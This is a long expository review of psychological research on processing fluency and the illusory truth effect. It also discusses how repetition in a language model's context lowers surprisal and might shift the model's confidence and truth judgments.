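# Processing fluency and familiarity in language models' confidence and truth judgments

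## What processing fluency is, and what would count as it in a language model

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, understands or recalls a piece of information. Psychologists study it because people treat that ease as a clue to other things, including truth. Suppose someone takes a true-or-false quiz in which half the items are false, and one item reads "Magpies can count to nine". When they hear the same sentence in conversation a week later, they understand it a little more easily than they would have without the quiz, and are a little more inclined to believe it, although the quiz gave them no reason to. Psychologists call this rise in judged truth after an earlier encounter the illusory truth effect.

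A language model, a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, can encounter the sentence in much the same way. A user pastes the quiz into a chat and asks the model to correct the spelling. Twenty messages later, the user asks how likely it is that magpies can count to nine. The quiz is still in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next token, including earlier turns of the conversation. If the model answers 70% but would have answered 50% without the quiz, this is spillover, an effect of earlier exposure on a later judgment for which that exposure provides no evidence.

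### Ease, familiarity and misattribution

Definitions of fluency differ on whether the person has to notice it. Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024), in *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, define it as a subjective experience of ease, but they also discuss "unfelt" fluency, which is processing that is fast without seeming so to the person. Repetition, sharper contrast and longer display all speed up processing, as reaction times show. Familiarity is the sense of having met something before, whether or not one knows where. Fluency and familiarity often occur together, and fluency can produce false familiarity, so people who process a new item easily may conclude that they have seen it before.

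Misattribution means taking a signal that has one cause as a sign of something else. The listener finds the magpie sentence easy to process because of the quiz, but takes that ease as a sign of truth. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, point out that people mostly try to say true things, so having heard a claim before is ordinarily some reason to believe it. In experiments on illusory truth, though, the ease comes from a setting where having heard the claim before is no reason to believe it.

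Ease of processing, the experience of ease and the final judgment are separate, and ease of processing can change without changing the judgment. In the experiment in *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning*, participants processed some material measurably faster, but their judgments did not differ significantly. The distinction matters for language models because their ease of processing is simple to measure, while the experience of ease may not exist in them.

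### Surprisal and perplexity

What a model has in place of felt ease is a probability for every possible next token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, considering everything that came before:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A token to which the model assigned a probability near one has a surprisal near zero. Research on people gives some reason to treat surprisal as a counterpart of processing difficulty. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, analysed the eye movements of 360 English readers and found that time spent on a word rose roughly linearly with the surprisal a language model assigned to it. Brielmann and Dayan, whose work Yoo and colleagues discuss, propose that people process a stimulus fluently when their internal model of the world makes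 it predictable.

Perplexity turns surprisal into one number for a whole text of N tokens, by averaging and then undoing the logarithm:

perplexity = exp[(1/N) × Σ −log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)]

Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, interpret perplexity as a branching factor, roughly the number of words the model is effectively choosing among at each step. Its lowest possible value is 1.

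Here is the magpie sentence with invented probabilities, natural logarithms, and each word counted as one token.

| Token | Probability, first time | Surprisal | Probability, second time | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpies | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| can | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| count | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| to | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| nine | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
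| Average | | 3.68 | | 0.37 |

The sentence has a perplexity of exp(3.68), about 40, the first time it appears and exp(0.37), about 1.4, the second time. The opening word is still fairly uncertain the second time, because nothing before it signals that the sentence will repeat, but once "Magpies" has appeared, the remaining words are easy to predict. The probability of "nine", in the last row, rose from 0.02 to 0.95 because the quiz contained "nine". If the quiz had contained "six", the probability of "six" would have risen instead, regardless of what magpies can actually do.

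Low perplexity does not guarantee quality either. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a handful of generated passages, and a passage made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities.

### Why the second appearance is easy

Nearly all language models are transformers, a network design that uses components called attention heads to pass information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied one kind, the induction head, which completes patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

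It takes two heads, in different layers. The first copies a record of the previous token into each position, so the position of "can" in the quiz carries the information that "Magpies" came before it. When "Magpies" appears again, the second head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "can" as the next token. The same process then predicts "count" after "can", and so on to the end. The rule works for arbitrary tokens, including random strings that did not appear in the model's training data. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that related circuits match tokens that are merely similar. If so, a paraphrase could gain some of the benefit of repetition.

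It is less certain how much of a large model's behaviour induction heads explain, because Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small models but mostly correlations for large ones. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different sets of heads in twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters. Learning a new task from a few examples depended mainly on another type of head, which carries a compact representation of the task. Induction heads mattered more for the general fall in surprisal as a text goes on, at least in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads cut prediction of synthetic sequences to chance in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and badly damaged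 it in a 3-billion one, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads therefore explain why a repeated sentence becomes predictable much better than they explain what a model then concludes from it.

Repetition makes text easier to predict for language models to a far greater degree than for people. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, had 100 volunteers guess upcoming words in story passages that repeated, and gave the same passages to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For one passage, human and model accuracy correlated at 0.87 the first time through, 0.24 the second time and 0.05 the third. People improved modestly, while GPT-2 was close to perfect after a single presentation. The researchers traced the gap to induction heads in the middle of the network, and biasing attention there towards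 recent words made the model's later guesses more like people's. Larger models behave similarly. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues placed a copy of a paragraph before it in the context, surprisal fell to near zero even in a 70-billion-parameter model, and no longer predicted how long people spent rereading. In eleven newer open models, Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found that a few repetitions make continuing the loop so probable that a common sampling method discards every alternative.

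### What would count

Lower surprisal is an analogue of fluency, but it does not show that the model feels anything. It also does not amount to misattribution, since a model can easily predict the second occurrence of "Magpies can count to nine" and still assign a 50% probability to the claim being true.

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse confidence about the next token with confidence that a claim is true. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) tracked models through ten cycles of a repeating text, found that token probabilities rose while entropy (the spread of the probabilities) fell, and described low entropy as higher confidence. This is confidence about which token comes next, and it can be nearly total even when the text is false.

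A model shows something like the human effect only if an earlier mention of a claim both makes its wording easier to predict and changes the model's judgment of whether it is true, even though the mention was no evidence. The case would be stronger if the claims whose surprisal fell most also gained most in judged truth. Experiments in which the answer is the repeated wording need particular care. If the model is asked "How high can magpies count?" after the quiz, copying alone will raise the probability of "nine". Asking whether the sentence is true avoids this problem, because copying "nine" does not answer that question.

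### Confidence, calibration and honesty

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two ways. Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as the probability of the letter it chose in a multiple-choice question. For an open question, they can let the model answer, ask it whether the answer is true, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". Stated confidence is what the model reports in words or numbers when asked, such as "I'm 70% sure". Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token confidence generally separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. The two measures can therefore differ, and repeating a claim might change one but not the other.

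Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

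With 100 invented answers in three bins:

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 20 | 55% | 12 (60%) | 5 points |
| 65–85% | 30 | 75% | 21 (70%) | 5 points |
| 85–100% | 50 | 95% | 40 (80%) | 15 points |

The error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10 percentage points. The lowest bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, but the direction of the gap doesn't affect the result.

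Suppose an irrelevant earlier mention now raises confidence in the 20 least certain answers from 55% to 75% without changing the answers, so accuracy stays the same. These answers join the middle bin, which then holds 50 answers at 75% confidence, 33 of them (66%) correct. The gap in that bin is 9 points, and the overall error rises to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 15 = 12 points.

Calibration is also different from what Steyvers and Peters call metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. In one multiple-choice test they describe, GPT-3.5 was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 78% of the time, yet it was overconfident throughout. If repetition raised confidence in every answer by five points, calibration would shift but sensitivity would stay the same.

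Honesty, in the sense relevant to these experiments, means having confidence that matches the grounds for a claim. A model whose confidence rises from 50% to 70% because of a spelling exercise falls short of this, even if the claim turns out to be true. Factual sycophancy is narrower. It means moving towards a false belief that the user states without support, on a question the model would otherwise get right. The user who pasted in the quiz expressed no belief, so a shift there is spillover, not sycophancy. A user who insists on a false claim five times supplies both repetition and social pressure, and an experiment has to separate their effects.

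### Four distinctions

Familiarity may come from the context or from training. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, distinguish these two kinds of memory. A model may complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo" because it learned the fact in training, and it may predict a minor character's name in a long novel because the name is still intact in its context thousands of words later. Experimenters can delete a sentence from the context and run the same model again. Training is much harder to edit, so they often estimate familiarity instead. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the probability of a statement's object token. For statements about where cities are, the average probability under Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, was 0.236 for true statements,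 0.229 for false ones and about 0.02 for synthetic ones. This kind of familiarity separates known material from unknown material but hardly separates true from false. Comparing famous names with obscure ones raises another problem, because the model has usually seen more evidence about the famous ones.

Repetition can be evidence. By probability theory, a mention should change the odds of a claim by this factor:

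odds after = odds before × P(mention if true) ÷ P(mention if false)

If the quiz-setter was equally likely to include the magpie sentence whether it was true or false, the factor is 1 and a 50% estimate should stay at 50%. If a user asserts the sentence, and would be twice as likely to do so if it were true, the estimate should rise from 50% to 67%. Revising an answer based on information in the context is called in-context updating, and here it is the correct response. A third assertion from the same user adds almost nothing, because someone who believes a claim will repeat it whether or not it is true. Mikell and Powell use "incidental exposure" for encounters that carry no information about whether a claim is true, and they criticize some earlier human studies for not clearly separating the two cases. Participants in those studies rated how interesting statements were without being warned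 that some were false, so they might reasonably have assumed that all were true. An unlabelled sentence in a model's prompt is ambiguous in the same way.

A rise in truth ratings is hard to interpret without ratings of other qualities. In the mere exposure effect, people give higher ratings for liking and other favourable qualities to paintings, faces and brand names they have seen before. If a model rates repeated statements higher for truth, and equally higher for interest and importance, it may be giving higher ratings to any statement it has seen before. Even a rise confined to truth may not show belief, because believing one claim should also affect judgments of related claims. Mikell and Powell therefore show people a sentence such as "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986" and then ask them to rate a statement about the loss of the shuttle Columbia in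 2003. A lower truth rating for the second statement is hard to explain by ease of processing, since reading the first did not make the second harder to process.

Finally, exposure can change a model's answer or only its confidence in that answer. If a model calls the magpie claim false both times, first with 90% confidence and then with 65%, a count of correct answers would not show the change. Another model might go from 51% "false" to 51% "true", which would count as a reversed answer even though the probability it assigns to "true" rose by only two points.

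## People judge repeated statements truer

The first experiment on repetition and belief measured degrees of certainty, so it could detect shifts too small to change a judgment from false to true. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave college students 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how certain they were that each was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few students were likely to know whether they were true. They included the true statement "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and the false statement "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (the capybara is a rodent).

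The students did this three times, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the other 40 were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones did not change. If the students had simply become more generous raters over the month, ratings of the new statements would have risen too. Looking up the answers between sessions can't explain the rise either, because that would have lowered the ratings of the false statements, which also rose.

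### How large the effect is

Researchers measure the effect by comparing a statement's ratings at the first and second encounters, or by comparing ratings of repeated and new statements. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies and estimated the effect at d = 0.39 between first and second encounters and d = 0.50 between repeated and new statements. Here d is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and psychologists conventionally call 0.50 a medium effect.

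Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, pooled the individual answers of 12,249 participants in 59 studies. Where participants could answer only "true" or "false", repeating a statement multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 1.87. For an average participant and statement, this raised the probability of answering "true" from about 51% to about 66%. On rating scales, repetition added 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a little under half a point out of six. The database covers only studies with openly available data, so it is not a random sample of the field.

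In the rating-scale data, the effect of repetition varied much more across participants (standard deviation 0.10) than across statements (0.03). If the effect follows a bell curve across people with an average of 0.08, roughly a fifth of them show no effect or the opposite one. There is therefore no single human effect size to compare a language model with.

The effect also extends beyond trivia. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists experiments that found it for rumours, opinions, moral judgments, product claims, health information and fake news.

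### Whether knowledge protects

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings even for people who knew the correct answer. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition matters only when people do not know it. The study used statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" and checked afterwards what each participant knew. Participants who could name the cyclops as the one-eyed giant of Greek myth still rated a sentence giving that role to the Minotaur as truer if they had read it before.

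The researchers then compared two accounts of how people combine knowledge with ease of processing. In the knowledge-first account, people search their memory for the answer, and ease sways them only if the search fails. In the fluency-first account, ease can settle the answer outright, and people use their knowledge only when it does not. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that ease leads them to answer "true", and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. For a false statement, the probability of answering "true" is then:

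knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Repetition raises F. In this table, with invented values, F rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and G is 0.5.

| False statement | Knowledge first: new | Knowledge first: repeated | Fluency first: new | Fluency first: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer (K = 0) | 55% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| People usually retrieve it (K = 0.9) | 5.5% | 6.5% | 14.5% | 33.5% |

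The fluency-first and knowledge-first accounts differ sharply on well-known falsehoods but not on obscure ones. According to Heck and Schmidt, if people rely on fluency first, repetition makes them worse at telling true statements from false ones. If they rely on knowledge first, repetition only sways those who lack the relevant knowledge.

In 2015 the fluency-first account fitted the data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) identified two problems with the knowledge-first equations. Fluency (F) and guessing (G) entered the equations only in combination, so the data could not separate them. The equations also assumed that people use their knowledge equally well on true and false statements. Someone who knows that many desert animals sleep during the day will probably find it easier to confirm a sentence saying so than to reject one saying they sleep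 at night. With both problems corrected, the two accounts fitted seven earlier data sets about equally well, so those data could not distinguish between them.

They then ran two experiments with 324 people in all. In the first, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged those statements and 60 new ones true or false. The researchers told them beforehand that some statements were false and checked that they had understood. This meets Mikell and Powell's objection to earlier studies that gave no such warning. Repetition still increased "true" answers, by d = 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first account fitted these answers well and the fluency-first account badly.

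The second experiment gave less clear results. Before each judgment, 126 students read either a helpful cue or an irrelevant one. For example, the helpful cue for the statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Helpful cues made the students much better at separating true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition, although they should have if knowledge came first. The knowledge-first account again fitted better than its rival, but this time the answers departed significantly from the predictions of both. Even if the account is right, that does not mean knowledge reliably protects people from the effect of repetition, since they often fail to retrieve what they know.

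### Implausible claims

In both accounts, ease either decides an answer or does not. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), discussed in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022), suggested instead that repetition raises people's internal sense of truth by the same small amount for every statement, but that the increase is hard to see when a statement is extremely plausible or implausible.

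Suppose this internal sense varies from person to person along a bell curve, and repetition raises it by 0.4 standard deviations for every statement. A statement that 50% of people call true when it is new would rise to 66%. One that 2.3% call true would rise only to 5.5%, and one that 0.1% call true would rise to 0.5%, a change too small for most experiments to detect. The effect would therefore look largest for ambiguous statements, even though repetition raises the internal sense equally for every statement. When Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested 503 people on 80 statements, the gain peaked at statements that about 53% of participants called true, which was not statistically distinguishable from the midpoint that an equal increase predicts. But they averaged over participants, so the gain for a claim that most people found absurd may have come from the few who found it credible.

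This makes the 2025 result harder to interpret. The smaller gain for implausible falsehoods is evidence against the idea that ease of processing alone determines people's answers. But it does not show that knowledge blocked the effect of repetition, because the same underlying effect on every statement would also have produced a smaller gain for implausible ones.

Lacassagne and colleagues measured the effect of repetition on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true), which can detect small shifts that a true-or-false question would mostly miss. They showed 232 people eight very implausible statements, such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs", five times each, and then asked them to rate these and new statements. New statements averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2 (d = 0.28), so participants still firmly rejected the repeated statements but rated them as slightly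 less false. Only 53% of participants shifted in that direction, while 19% did not shift and 28% rated the repeated statements as more false.

Starting plausibility may also explain why repetition seemed to affect belief in trivia more than belief in conspiracy theories. Béna and colleagues found an effect about four times larger for trivia, but their participants also found the trivia more believable to begin with. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) is a registered replication of that experiment with 296 people, statements matched on plausibility, and the main hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. On a six-point scale, repetition raised conspiracy statements from 2.83 to 2.91 (d = 0.18) and false trivia from 2.80 to 2.95 (d = 0.26). The difference between those gains was not significant in the planned analysis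 and only just significant in an additional one, so a slightly larger effect for trivia remains possible.

### From one exposure to twenty-seven

Most experiments repeat a statement once or a few times. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, repeated statements up to 27 times. Participants rated how interesting they found a series of obscure facts, some of which appeared repeatedly. A week later, they returned to rate the truth of those facts and new ones from 1 to 6. The first experiment had 51 participants and the second had 57.

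| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The first exposure produced about half the total rise in each experiment. In the second, the other 26 exposures together added 0.61 points, about as much as the first. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each equal gain requires multiplying the number of exposures by the same factor. Truth ratings correlated more strongly with the logarithm of the number of exposures than with the number itself (0.56 against 0.47 in the second experiment). However, they compared the logarithm only with a straight line, and ratings barely changed after nine exposures, so diminishing returns are better established than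 the exact shape of the curve.

A similar curve in a language model would be hard to interpret. One earlier copy of a passage already brings its surprisal close to zero, so if the model's truth judgments followed predictability, they should rise most after the first mention and little after later ones. A model that treated the mentions as testimony from one source should show much the same pattern, because a source that repeats itself adds almost no evidence.

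More repetition can even backfire when people notice an attempt to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect persuasion and trust the speaker less, which lowered belief again. People have little reason for this suspicion when they read obscure facts on a plain screen.

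A single exposure is enough to raise belief in false news. In two studies with 949 and 940 participants, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand showed participants made-up headlines from the 2016 US presidential campaign. Hassan and Barber report that participants found headlines they had already seen more believable, even when the headlines were labeled as disputed or went against their politics. Pennycook and colleagues found no such increase for extreme statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square". They showed these statements only once beforehand and used a coarser scale than Lacassagne and colleagues later did.

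### Remembering who said it

People should believe a claim less when it comes from an unreliable source, but they can only make that adjustment if they remember the source. Begg, Anas and Farinacci argued in 1992 that remembering the source and finding the statement familiar influence belief separately. A person might forget that a claim came from a known liar and still find it familiar. Later work by Hassan and Barber supports this view, citing experiments in which repetition raised belief even though participants knew the source was unreliable.

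Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested whether a claim's source changes the effect of repetition. They asked 527 people to read 60 claims about products with invented brand names. Coloured labels identified some claims as advertising and others as results of a scientific study, and the rest had no label. After doing a few sums, participants rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones, all without labels. They rated repeated claims clearly higher, and repetition accounted for 23% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain. Repetition raised ratings for claims labelled as advertising almost as much as for the others, and the small difference fell just short of statistical significance.

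This result helps separate familiarity from evidence. A scientific test is much better evidence for a product claim than an advertisement, so participants who were updating on evidence should have raised their ratings much more for the study results. They did not, and changing the share of advertising from 20% to 60% of the claims made no difference either. The most likely explanation is that they had forgotten most of the labels. A language model still has access to a label next to a claim in its context when it is asked about the claim, so if it ignores the label, forgetting in the human sense cannot be the reason.

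People judge repeated statements truer even when a reliable adviser tells them whether each statement is true. Unkelbach and Greifeneder gave participants advice on each statement and told some of them that the adviser was 100% accurate. Participants followed more reliable advisers more closely, but repetition raised their truth judgments by about the same amount regardless of the adviser's accuracy.

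### What weakens the effect

In these experiments, judging a claim's truth at the first encounter protected best against the effect of repetition. Bell and colleagues reran their experiment with 519 new participants, who rated each claim's truth while first reading it instead of only reading it. Later, their ratings of repeated and new claims did not differ significantly, and repetition explained less than 1% of the remaining variation. The two groups were recruited separately rather than randomly assigned within one experiment, but both were large and saw the same materials.

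It is less clear why this works. Brashier and colleagues had found that checking facts at first exposure protects people at least when they know the relevant facts, but nobody could have known anything about Yabu. Bell and colleagues suggest that people store a "true" or "false" tag with each claim they judge and sometimes retrieve it later. This would fit the finding that claims labelled as advertising now received slightly lower ratings than other repeated claims, since participants may have remembered doubting them. However, Nadarevic and Erdfelder found that the effect came back when they delayed the final ratings by a week. That may be why it appeared in the original 1977 experiment, in which students judged truth in every session but the sessions were two weeks apart.

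However, delay weakens the ordinary effect. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had participants sort trivia statements by topic, then rate different subsets for truth immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. They analysed data from 567 people and reported to the European Association of Social Psychology that the effect shrank at every interval, whereas the 2010 meta-analysis had found no influence of delay. Forgetting could explain both patterns. The effect fades as the statement becomes less familiar, but people who forget that a statement was judged false lose a defence against the effect.

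In three experiments in *"Questioning" the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025), people first saw little-known claims phrased as questions. This reduced the later rise in judged truth but did not eliminate it.

Warnings have mixed results, partly because they tell people different things. Bell and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalbert and colleagues in which a warning that many of the statements were false substantially reduced the effect of repetition. When Unkelbach and Stahl told participants that every statement in the first phase was false, participants began to treat ease of processing as a sign of falsehood. Fact-checkers' labels on individual headlines were less effective.

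Truth ratings may fall after a warning because people become more sceptical in general, rather than because they rely less on familiarity. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, separated these explanations by comparing ratings of repeated and new statements. Warnings specifically reduced the gain from repetition. Even without a warning, people rated both repeated and new statements as less true when the surrounding statements were obviously false than when they were obviously true. An experiment on a language model also needs to compare repeated and new claims, because an instruction that makes the model doubt everything would lower its rating of a repeated claim without changing the effect of repetition.

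## People mistake ease for truth, memory and knowledge

Repetition can raise belief even when people don't mistake ease for truth. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, point out that people may remember hearing a claim before and conclude that the second hearing confirms it. To separate ease from memory, psychologists have tested cases where the two should push belief in opposite directions. They have also made statements easier to read without repeating them.

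### False fame

In 1989 Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko had people read a list of names and later judge which names were famous. According to Macmillan's *Memory for Names*, participants tested after 24 hours tended to call names from the list famous, whether or not they were. Psychologists call this the false fame effect.

In a companion study, *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) tested whether reading a name makes people more likely to judge it famous. They matched moderately famous names, such as Satchel Paige and Christopher Wren, with names of unknown people, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. In their first experiment, 64 students read a list of names aloud. Half of them also listened for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits as they read. The students then judged whether each of 80 names was famous. Half of the names came from the list,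 and half of both the listed and the new names were famous, so having read a name was no evidence of fame. Even so, reading an unknown name raised the chance of a "famous" answer from about 14% to 25%, and reading a famous one raised it from about 51% to 66%.

Distraction did not change these gains, although it cut the share of listed names that students could later recognise from 65% to 43%. A name could therefore become familiar without the student remembering where it came from.

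In the next two experiments the list contained only unknown names, and the students knew this before they judged fame, so anyone who remembered a name from the list could be sure it was not famous. Forty students took part in one experiment and 32 in the other. The table gives the share of unknown names they called famous.

| Students | New names | Names read earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, not distracted | 31% | 19% |
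| Second experiment, distracted while reading the list | 17% | 27% |
| Third experiment, not distracted | 18% | 13% |
| Third experiment, distracted while judging fame | 14% | 28% |

Students who weren't distracted remembered enough of the list to reject its names. Distracted students called those names famous more often than new names, even though being on the list meant that a name wasn't famous. Evidence can't explain this result, because under the odds formula, a name's presence on the list should have reduced its odds of fame to zero.

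Students distracted while reading also became more cautious, calling 49% of the famous names famous, against 62% for undistracted students. Their caution lowered the figures for every kind of name, but they still called names they had read famous more often than names they hadn't. Among the names that Jacoby and colleagues estimated the students had failed to recognise, having read a name made students in both groups 20 percentage points more likely to call it famous.

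Misattribution is easy to produce with fame, because famous names are familiar and the instructions encouraged students to judge by familiarity. But Begg and colleagues found a similar effect for truth in 1992. According to Reber and Unkelbach, participants learned that statements from a male source were true and those from a female source false, or the reverse. They later judged the "false" statements true more often than new statements.

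People's expectations also affect how they interpret familiarity. Banaji adapted the original procedure by having participants read 72 names and judge fame one or two days later. Participants had a lower threshold for calling a familiar man's name famous than a familiar woman's.

### Statements that are easier to read

Changing the colour of a statement alters how easy it is to read without adding any memory of its content. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 students to judge 32 statements each, such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance, and the harder-to-read ones true at chance level. The effect was small (about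 d = 0.13), roughly a quarter of the usual effect of repetition.

Rhyme has a similar effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people thought "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", though the two mean the same thing.

Ease may matter most when it is unexpected. In an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams that Reber and Unkelbach discuss, people read real words, pronounceable nonwords such as HENSION, and awkward ones such as STOFWUS. They processed the real words fastest but most often mistook new nonwords like HENSION for items they had seen before. Whittlesea and Williams concluded that an easy nonword seems familiar because its ease is surprising, whereas people expect real words to be easy. Hansen and colleagues extended the idea to truth in 2008, reporting that high contrast increased a statement's judged truth most when the statement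 followed several low-contrast ones.

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, did not replicate that finding. In their two online studies, people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not judge them truer. An unexpected switch in contrast did not affect truth judgments either. When they combined their results with the published studies, the effect of colour on truth judgments looked less robust than psychologists had thought. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) likewise describes the results for visual contrast as mixed and the effect of repetition as very robust. Repetition has also been studied far more. The meta-analysis by Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, covers 182 studies and 31,184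 participants.

A change of colour may affect ease too little to shift many judgments. But repetition may also work partly through something that colour lacks, such as a memory of the claim's meaning. Until someone compares colour and repetition at the same level of ease, the colour experiments only weakly support the idea that ease by itself makes a statement seem true.

A better-known claim about reading ease has not held up in replications. In 2007 Alter and colleagues reported that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully. They gave 40 students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Of the students who read it in a normal font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read it in a barely legible one. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled this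 experiment with 16 replication attempts, for a total of 7,365 people according to *The study that just won't die*. It found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on the share of problems solved, although they slowed people down slightly. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) also found no benefit, regardless of people's skill with numbers.

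### Confidence and the feeling of knowing

People often sense whether they know an answer before they recall it, which psychologists call a feeling of knowing. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Reder and Ritter asked participants to decide very quickly whether they could recall the answer to an arithmetic problem or would have to work it out. When a problem combined familiar numbers with a new operation, people tended to think they could recall an answer they had never learned. Their early feeling came from the terms of the question, not from partial recall of the answer.

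Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, showed that people's feeling of knowing a word can change independently of their ability to recall it. Participants first rated how pleasant they found some words. They then studied word pairs, half of which began with a word they had rated, and later tried to recall the second word of each pair from the first. Having rated the first word strengthened their feeling of knowing the second but did not help them recall it. Producing the second word themselves during study, instead of just reading it, improved recall but did not strengthen the feeling.

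Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that the feeling of knowing depends first on how familiar the question seems. If it seems familiar enough, people search their memory, and how much comes to mind also affects the feeling.

Familiarity with a possible answer also raises confidence. Kelley and Lindsay found in 1993 that people who had recently read an answer to a general-knowledge question gave it faster and with more confidence, whether it was right or wrong. For example, someone who has just read the name "Hickok" may confidently give it as Buffalo Bill's surname, which was actually Cody.

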